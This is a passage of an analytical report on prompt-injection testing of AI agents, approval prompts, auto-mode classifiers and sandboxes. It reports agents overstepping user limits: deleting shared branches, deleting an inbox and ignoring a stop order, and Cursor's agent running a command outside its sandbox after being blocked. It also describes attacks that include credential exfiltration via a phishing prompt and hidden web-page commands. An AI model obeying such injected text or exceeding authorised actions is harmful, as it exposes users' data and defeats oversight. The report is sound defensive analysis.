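Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic says it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the model's card, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. But Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a technology blog post, this weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves.

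The surface tests wouldn't reveal this weakness, because they put the hostile text in web pages, files and other tool results. A model can therefore improve on every surface and still become easier to attack through pasted text, as in Anthropic's February phishing exercise.

### Why Opus 4.6 scored 0% in coding and 17.8% in computer use

The results for Opus 4.6 seem to show a large difference between surfaces. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that an attack on the model fails every time in a coding environment, but "that same attack" succeeds 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface.

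The numbers are right, but they come from different attacks. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had reached 0% on the older computer-use test with extended thinking, so Anthropic and Gray Swan produced a stronger attacker for computer use. They had not yet done this for coding.

Anthropic also ran the older computer-use attacker on Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded with extended thinking. Without it, 0.29% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 7.14% of the scenarios, or one in 14. So with extended thinking, the attack success rate for the same model on the same surface was 0% with the older attacker and 17.8% with the newer one.

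The results for Opus 4.5 also suggest that its resistance to attack in coding and in computer use was more similar than it looked. Without extended thinking, the older attackers succeeded in 0.7% of attempts in coding and 0.71% in computer use.

By May, Shade could no longer find successful attacks on the latest models in coding either, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. This version's attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded at nearly the same rate in coding (7.03%) as in computer use (7.14%). The May results don't include Opus 4.6, so the cards don't show what its coding rate would have been against the stronger attacker. Its 0% in coding came from an earlier attacker, and is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was much safer in a code editor than on a desktop.

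### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

The February results also raise a question about repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 4.6 in computer use, *p* is 17.8%. The formula gives an 86% chance of success within ten attempts, and the chance that 200 attempts all fail is about one in 100 quadrillion. An attacker should therefore have broken all 14 scenarios, but Shade broke 11 (78.6%).

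At least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong. The scenarios may differ in difficulty. If attacks never succeeded in three scenarios and succeeded 22.7% of the time in each of the other 11, the average success rate would be 17.8%, and 200 attempts at each scenario would almost certainly break exactly 11. The actual success rates probably don't divide this neatly, but the three unbroken scenarios must have been much harder than average. If attempts within a scenario are independent, 200 failures in a row are unlikely unless the scenario's success rate is below about 1.5%.

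Attempts may also depend on each other. Shade revises its earlier attacks, so if the model reliably detects the idea behind one, the next 50 variations may fail for the same reason. The published totals can't separate this dependence from differences in difficulty.

The same calculation shows how misleading an average can be for Opus 5. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%), and for both the formula predicts about a two-in-three chance of success within 200 attempts. But Shade broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. About 15 of its 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded, all in that one scenario, while the coding successes were spread much more widely.

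Which rate matters depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who can open issues on a public code project can keep rewording an attack on the agent that sorts those issues. An attacker who hides text on an obscure web page may get only one chance with each visitor. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have a harder time than Shade, because they don't know how the target is set up and repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught.

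But one attacker can also reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned page and the attack works 0.2% of the time, the expected number of compromised agents is 20, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Can the tests rank the surfaces?

The table doesn't show which surface is the most dangerous, because the answer depends on the measure. Without safeguards, Opus 5 looks weakest in the browser by share of successful attempts, at 3.70% compared with about 0.5% elsewhere. It looks weakest in coding by share of scenarios broken, since Shade broke 13 of 40 there, compared with 11 of 129 in the browser. However, Shade had 20 times as many attempts per coding scenario as the browser attacker had per website.

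Automated software produced the coding attacks, while professionals produced the browser attacks, so a higher browser rate could mean either that browsing is harder to protect or that the professionals were better attackers. The change in the browser test between February and May shows how much the choice of attacks can affect the rate. The attacks broke 2% of the scenarios for Opus 4.6 and 63% for Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 had scored close to zero on the older kind of test.

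It is safer to compare different models on the same test. The May and July cards give the same rates without safeguards for Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces, so Anthropic probably used the same attacks for both. The July card has these rates for successful attempts without safeguards, with extended thinking:

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
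| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 resisted attacks about as well as Opus 5 in coding and computer use, but eight times as many browser attacks succeeded against it. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks in the browser, where attackers succeeded in nine of the 129 scenarios, compared with 71 for Mythos 5. Testing Mythos 5 only as a coding agent would not have revealed its weakness in the browser.

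These comparisons are better evidence than the February contrast that resistance varies by surface. They hold the attacks constant, so the attacker's strength can't explain why a model did well in one column and badly in another. Mythos 5's browser result could still depend on the particular attacks used. The red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic notes that they may not capture weaknesses specific to other models.

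Extended thinking also has different effects on different surfaces. It reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A developer therefore can't treat extended thinking as a general protection against injection.

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large on every surface, but it may overstate how much harder Opus 5 is to attack. Shade learned its coding attacks on earlier models and used them on Opus 5. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might have found other attacks.

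### The Gray Swan benchmarks

Gray Swan also maintains benchmarks built from attacks that people discovered in competitions. Until mid-2026, Anthropic reported results on Agent Red Teaming (ART), which Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. ART has 19 scenarios and measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 100 attempts. Gray Swan took its attacks from a competition in which thousands of people refined attacks on leading models, and chose the ones that worked on several models.

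With extended thinking, the attack success rate within 100 attempts was 21.7% for Opus 4.6 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. Strangely, Opus 4.6 did better without extended thinking, at 14.8%. Anthropic couldn't investigate this properly because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's responses private, which stops developers from training on the test.

ART covers only tool use, and its attacks had become too simple for current models. In July, Anthropic replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, built with Gray Swan, the UK institute, its US counterpart and other model developers. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool use. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

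| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more than the rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 38% after 15 attempts, nearly twice the 20.0% in the table. The attacks apparently work repeatedly in some scenarios and rarely in others, as in the computer-use test.

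Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with competitors' models, but the setup may have put Claude at a disadvantage. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran through public interfaces that may include some. Government institutes also helped build the benchmark. However, the attacks are fixed and were chosen because they work on several models, which makes the test harder but could leave out an attack that works only on Claude.

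The published rates combine all 28 scenarios, so they don't show where each model is weak. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that most of the remaining weakness of Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, on this benchmark is in graphical computer use. In the Shade tests, however, the model largely matched leading models in both coding and computer use. Two tests can therefore give different impressions of how well the same model resists attack in computer use.

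### Live bug bounties

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated, but people competing for money will look for new ones. For the May card, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking Opus 4.8, other Claude models and models from other companies. There were 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browser use. The organisers hid each model's identity so that participants couldn't deliberately concentrate on one company's models.

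This test is closer to a real attack than the others, because people could watch how Opus 4.8 itself responded and adjust their attacks. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 4.6 but worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 also did better than all comparable models from other companies. The Claude models again ran without product safeguards, so Anthropic regards the results as a lower limit on how well its finished products resist attack.

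The success rate counts every attempt, but each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so someone who struggled could add dozens of failures and at most one success. The rate is therefore useful for comparing models in the same competition but doesn't measure how likely a determined expert is to succeed eventually. Four scenarios per surface are also too few to rank coding against browsing.

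### What do other developers disclose?

In February, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers broken down by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. The July comparison added rates for OpenAI's and Meta's models, but only one overall rate for each number of attempts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker as a coding agent or as a computer-use agent. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because the organisers had used that model to find some of the attacks.

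This makes it hard to choose between products. Someone deciding between Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas needs to know how each product, with its own safeguards, responds to the same attacks. Anthropic's browser test runs only Claude models, in Anthropic's software. The academic browser tests described earlier mostly use different models and don't reproduce Anthropic's safeguards.

Publishing more numbers can also make a company look worse than one that publishes none. Anthropic's figures include a model that failed in 71 of 129 browser scenarios. Another company's models may do better or worse, so a missing figure isn't evidence of a good result.

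Anthropic's disclosures are hard to compare over time because it replaced the browser test in May and dropped ART in July. This was reasonable, since a test that every model passes gives no information. But Opus 4.6 doesn't appear in the newer tests, so the cards don't show how much browser resistance improved between February and July.

### Has anyone solved prompt injection in the browser?

In July, auto mode stopped every browser attack on Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases the claim in its title on this result, and contrasts it with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

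The attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios when Opus 5 ran with auto mode. Without safeguards, they broke 11 with extended thinking and 15 without it. Auto mode also reduced the number for Opus 4.8 from 81 to one, and for Mythos 5 from 71 to zero. Since even a model that had failed in most of the scenarios reached zero with auto mode, the Opus 5 result is stronger evidence about auto mode than about the model.

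Anthropic offers auto mode in its products that connect to Chrome, so developers who use the model through the API can't rely on it. Even Anthropic's own users may not have it switched on. Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always runs the probes, but the July card gives no browser rate for Opus 5 with the probes alone.

An attack success rate of zero doesn't show how often safeguards interrupt harmless work. A filter that blocked every page would stop every attack. In February, Anthropic introduced new safeguards for Opus 4.6 that let attackers succeed in 0.77% of the browser scenarios, compared with 0.26% for the old ones. It preferred the new ones because they raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. The July browser results don't include a false alarm rate for auto mode, so they don't show how much harmless work it interrupts.

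Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, a true break rate of up to about 2.3% could still produce the observed zero. But the sample isn't random. It contains attacks that people found by working against Opus 4.7, before Opus 5 existed and without auto mode as the target. An attacker who can study the current product would look for attacks that get past its probes and classifier.

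Earlier attack success rates at or near zero rose once the attacks improved. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had a rate of 0% in computer use with extended thinking, but a stronger attacker then succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of attempts. Opus 4.8 had a rate close to zero on the automated browser test before professionals found attacks that worked 31.5% of the time. The same may not happen to Opus 5 with auto mode, because an attacker has to defeat two separate layers, but it would be unwise to treat a zero as a permanent property of the model.

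OpenAI's view and Anthropic's result are compatible. OpenAI was talking about a complete solution, like the one programmers have for SQL injection, while Anthropic showed that one product resisted a particular set of attacks. That is an improvement for users, because most attackers will reuse known methods. But anyone who gives a browsing agent access to a bank account also has to consider attackers who find new methods.

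A better test would let experts attack Opus 5 directly with auto mode on. The May bug bounty tested models without product safeguards, and Anthropic was still setting up the bug bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model.

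## Should a person approve each action, or should the system limit what the agent can reach?

Even the most resistant models in those tests sometimes obeyed an attacker, and agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. A developer can try to stop an agent from acting on a bad decision by having a person approve each action first, or by restricting what the agent can reach, whatever it decides to do.

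### The case for approval

The user knows what a task is for, but an access rule usually doesn't record that. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule that lets the agent delete branches doesn't specify which ones the user meant, but the user could have said immediately if asked.

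Approval is most valuable just before a step that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a permanent deletion. The Frontier Model Forum points out that confirmation at such a step can catch an error whether it came from faulty reasoning, a misunderstood instruction or an injection. Hard limits are less useful there, because an agent that pays invoices must be able to make payments.

All of this assumes that the person reads the request and understands it.

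### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports 97%.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 99% of all requests. The relevant measure is how often reviewers refuse harmful requests.

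Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue. Developers at work might be more careful, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts.

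Independent surveys suggest that people often approve agents' actions without checking them closely, though these surveys rely on what volunteers report about themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), so telling people about the risks may not make them more careful.

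Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Fewer than half of the survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review of agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

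Showing people more detail about an agent's steps doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which participants missed small but serious errors in a long display of the agent's steps.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because they have noticed a danger. But the rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, which describe the whole job before any work has happened.

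### Fewer prompts and more interruptions

A sandbox makes many permission prompts unnecessary, because the agent can work freely inside a boundary that the operating system enforces. Anthropic says its sandbox reduced these prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented or whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Experienced users reduce the work of approving actions by letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes off course. In Anthropic's usage data, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often.

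Relying on interruption works well for changes that a developer can reverse, such as edits to files under version control. It offers little protection against a single command that deletes a database before anyone can react. Interruption can also fail. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the case of a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

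### Letting a classifier approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, used as a classifier, makes most of the approval decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in this mode on every plan. So a developer who leaves the sandbox off now relies mainly on the classifier, unless they choose manual approval.

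Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent can read files and edit the project without a check, because the developer can review and undo those edits. Before the agent can run a shell command or change a file outside the project, the harness sends the classifier the developer's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive, and the contents of files and web pages, which might be hostile.

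The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons about the case before making a final decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to requiring the developer's approval.

In Anthropic's tests, this process blocked 0.4% of benign actions and missed 17% of "overeager" ones, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. For 1,000 benign and 100 overeager actions, those rates imply:

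| | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 benign actions | 996 | 4 |
| 100 overeager actions | 17 | 83 |

The quick decision alone would have blocked 85 of the benign actions and missed only about seven of the overeager ones. Anthropic accepted about ten more misses to get 81 fewer false alarms.

The estimate of 17 misses is uncertain. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Overeager actions are also likely to be much rarer than one in 11 in ordinary use. With 100 of them among 100,000 benign actions, the classifier would still miss 17, but it would also block 400 benign actions, so about five in six blocks would be false alarms.

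In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might take a request to tidy a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test focused on this weakness, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks such as deleting old branches or cancelling a job, and varied how precisely the request named the target. According to besthub.dev's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far, or 81%. Some of the study's 253 actions never reached the classifier, but it also missed 70% of the excessive actions that did.

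The 81% miss rate is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests ambiguous and also counted actions that auto mode allows without a check. It shows that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what they want.

A person should have the greatest advantage in those ambiguous cases, since the user knows what they meant. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used clearly dangerous commands, so it didn't test this advantage. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked by 0.6 percentage points.

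Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, however, and may choose manual approval for riskier work.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. In a test paid for by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against each of several models. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the test gives little evidence of how much auto mode adds for Claude.

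In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He describes a package whose instructions say that a certain command downloads model files needed for the tests. The command runs another package, which steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop this, because the command looks like ordinary setup. A person would probably approve it too.

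### When the user's own request is the attack

The prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions for Claude Code to read the employee's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times. This measures how reliably one prompt works on the agent, but not how many employees would fall for it.

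The action matched the employee's request, so a check on user intent had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. Asking the employee to approve each step wouldn't have been much safer, since the attacker had already persuaded them to run the prompt.

Blocking access to the credentials folder or to the outside address would have stopped the theft, because either limit applies regardless of who wrote the prompt or whether the request seems reasonable.

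Anthropic has since set auto mode's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. The decision on these actions no longer depends on the user's intent, but the classifier still has to recognise them. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

### Why Cowork has a virtual machine

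Manual approval made some sense for Claude Code because most of its users are developers, who can read a shell command and often know what it might damage. Cowork is for general office work. If it asked an accountant to approve a command that deletes every file with a certain ending, the accountant might not be able to tell whether the command would also delete something important.

Describing an agent's actions in plain language helps, but only up to a point. Yan studied 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions in everyday words. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed each action themselves, another had a model handle routine ones, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

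| Who decided | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which referred doubtful actions to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, so a person had approved each one that went ahead in that group. Fewer prompts didn't make these participants noticeably more careful. The people who wrote rules mostly avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

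Yan decided which actions counted as excessive, and some participants may have wanted them. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The participants also had no real money or data at risk. Still, even the group that saw every action described in plain words approved two in five of the excessive ones.

Anthropic concluded that a boundary should be absolute and always on when users lack the expertise to approve exceptions to it. It therefore built Cowork around a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on the user's desktop. Code in the virtual machine can see only the folder the user chooses to share and Claude's settings folder. The user's passwords stay in the real computer's password store. The virtual machine receives only a limited credential for the session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's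 login.

Users can share a folder as read-only, with permission to write, or with permission to write but not delete. The last option would stop the accountant's mistaken deletion, although an agent that can overwrite a file may still be able to destroy its contents. The system also has to follow any shortcut in the folder before checking whether access is allowed, because the shortcut could point to a file elsewhere on the computer.

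In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can let a command run outside. Cowork originally had no program that could make such an exception, and the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the harness outside so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem, and left code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections the code can use. However, the harness and any local tool servers run on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine.

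### What containment lets through, and what it hides

A boundary can work as designed and still let data out, as in the Cowork leak through Anthropic's own approved service. Preventing such leaks requires a filter that examines each request and not only its destination. Anthropic's new filter has to run inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the company's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Other services would need similar filters, which means writing and maintaining more custom software that could fail. In the Cowork leak, the established virtual machine software held, but a filter Anthropic had written itself failed.

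Agents have also occasionally got past the containment itself, so companies need to test the boundary as well as the model.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their employees' computers to look for signs of an attack, such as a program that suddenly reads hundreds of files. This software can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, which looks like a single process. A compromised agent could copy every file in the shared folder without triggering an alert that the same behaviour might trigger outside the virtual machine.

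Anthropic lets administrators collect Cowork's event logs, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Logs can help a company find out which files an agent opened, but by then the data may already have left its systems. A company has to weigh that loss of visibility against the benefit that a compromised agent could reach fewer files.

Isolation also doesn't keep data from the model provider. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new tool or connection the agent needs. Developers who find this tiresome may turn the sandbox off, much as they do with approval prompts.

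### Matching the control to the agent

Hard limits on access suit anything the agent should never need, such as a developer's SSH keys during an ordinary bug fix. A person is more useful for judging whether the overall plan is right and whether a permitted but irreversible step is the one they wanted. The following table applies this distinction to the five kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | Review a plan | Ask for approval before | Set hard limits on |
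|---|---|---|---|
| Code-running assistant | For long tasks that use several accounts | Sending, sharing or deleting through a connected account | Which accounts it can read, and where requests can go |
| Browsing agent | For tasks across several sites | Payments, messages and entering personal data | Logged-in access and the sites it can visit |
| Local coding agent | For large or unfamiliar changes | Releases, production changes and deletions without a backup | Files, credentials and network connections |
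| Multi-agent system | For the division of work and each agent's permissions | Releasing the combined result | Each agent's credentials, and the messages it can pass on |
| SDK-built agent | Once, when the builder designs the workflow | Exceptions, such as a large refund | The tools themselves, in ordinary code |

Approving a plan protects the user against injection only if the harness enforces the plan, as CaMeL and the fixed browsing programs do. Otherwise, the agent can still choose new actions after reading a hostile page, and approval mainly catches misunderstandings.

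The system can also reduce the number of irreversible steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin wherever the task permits. If an assistant saves ten emails as drafts, a person can review them together at the end instead of being interrupted ten times.

Code-running assistants already have a server-side container, so most of the remaining decisions are about connected accounts. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it, and if it can't send mail, the user never has to approve a message.

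Browsing agents depend more on approval, because they have to visit live pages and a click can have almost any effect. In a study of manipulative web pages, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent avoided more of the manipulation, often by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But watching the agent's written plan and the changing page was tiring, and they became less aware of the manipulation. It seems better to interrupt users at the payment page than to expect them to watch every click.

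Security for local coding agents should rely mainly on hard limits, because developers face so many approval requests and the credentials on their machines are so valuable. Automatic approval can then act as an additional check inside the sandbox. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a developer's repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

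In a multi-agent system, a person can't practically approve every message, and an automatic check can miss that a task differs from what the user asked for. A sub-agent gets its instructions from the lead agent, so a classifier that examined only the sub-agent would classify every task as authorised. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks the task when the lead delegates it, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the result goes back. If the second check finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the result, so the lead's credentials still need limits.

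With an SDK-built agent, the builder must also decide who approves an action. If a customer asks the furniture shop's agent for a €2,000 refund, that customer's own confirmation does nothing to protect the shop. The request should go to an employee who can see the order, and the shop's payment code should block any large refund without that employee's approval.

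## Should security rules follow the kinds of agent?

Matching controls to the kind of agent only helps if people can tell which kind they have. That is getting harder because coding tools now contain web browsers, and some personal agents run commands on the user's computer in response to a WhatsApp message. A company with a security rule for browsing agents might not think to apply it to a code editor, even though the editor may open the same hostile pages.

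### Browsers inside five coding tools

Many coding tools include a small browser so the agent can preview the web app it is building, read documentation or test an interface. On 29 October 2026, the security company Forever Security publicly disclosed flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code editor.

According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, an ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, which leads to three rules:

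- A web page can't run commands on the computer.
- A local file opened in the browser can't read the user's other files.
- Only the browser can write the address bar.

The vendors had relaxed security in their built-in browsers so that the agent could preview local projects or see what a tab contained. In each product, one of the three rules failed.

A web page could get Cursor's agent to run a command. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Cursor's browser let any page put text directly into the box where the developer writes to the agent. Forever's test page hid a command behind a button labelled "Start setup". The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer only had to press Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the first attempt, but the agent then ran the command outside it. The test command opened the calculator, but a real attacker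 could have started any program with the developer's full access. The attack depended on the model and didn't work every time.

Copilot let a page report its own address and checked only that the text looked like a web address. Forever displayed a fake sign-in form under the address of GitHub's real login page. The agent's list of open tabs also showed the false address, so asking the agent whether the page was genuine would probably not have helped.

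In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local web page could read files outside its project folder. A developer might download a project that looks like a financial report and ask the agent to set it up as the README describes. The agent then offers a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicks it. VS Code and Claude Desktop limited the page to the project folder, but they didn't apply this limit to web workers, which are background scripts that the page can start. Codex had no folder limit. On Forever's own machine, the page found SSH keys, npm tokens and password files, and sent them out without any visible sign.

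The page's own code steals the files, so the attack doesn't require the model to follow a hidden instruction, as with the Claude Code hooks described earlier. The agent still makes the attack more convincing, because the developer gets the link from their own assistant rather than a stranger.

### Which flaws are still open?

| Tool | What a page could do | Forever's report | Status on 29 October |
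|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | None before the fix | Fixed on 13 October |
| Codex | Read any file | 27 July | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Read any file | 10 September | Microsoft declined the report; not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read any file | 23 July | Anthropic declined the report; apparently fixed since |

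Cornelißen found no matching fix in the release notes for the versions of VS Code and Codex that came out on 28 and 29 October. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor had replied to Forever. Cursor fixed its flaw without a public notice or a version number that users could check.

Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. The flaw Noma reported is probably the one in Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, which Anthropic rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. In that case, an attacker disguised an HTML file as a test coverage report. The preview pane normally blocked scripts but let them run in files larger than 256 KB. Anthropic stopped these scripts from reading local files directly, but the researchers got around that fix with a web worker. A later version of the program blocked this method too.

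Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because of Workspace Trust, the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Their argument has some merit, because a developer who trusts a stranger's project may already be letting its setup scripts run with full access, so a hostile page could do little that a hostile script couldn't.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, told Help Net Security that the prompt gives no protection in practice because everyone trusts the project, since the tools are unusable otherwise. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, but his claim fits the evidence that people approve most of an agent's requests. VS Code and Claude Desktop also tried to limit local pages to the project folder, which would have been pointless if trusting a project meant giving its pages access to the whole disk.

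Weizman says teams that use Codex or VS Code should list the projects each machine trusts and check those projects' HTML files for the attack. Cornelißen suggests opening local pages in an ordinary browser and looking through unfamiliar projects before asking an agent to set them up.

### OpenClaw: a chat assistant with a coding agent's access

OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose skills marketplace attracted so much malware in early 2026, is also hard to place among the five kinds. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It ran in the background on a Mac, took instructions through WhatsApp, and carried them out with shell commands, file operations and calls to online services. Later versions worked with other messaging platforms, let users choose the model, and could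 load skills written by strangers.

People talk to OpenClaw as they would to a chat assistant, but the commands it runs aren't confined to a provider's container. It has the powers of a local coding agent, though many of its users can't tell whether a shell command is safe. It takes instructions by message, so its security also depends on the user's messaging account, which a coding agent in a terminal doesn't use.

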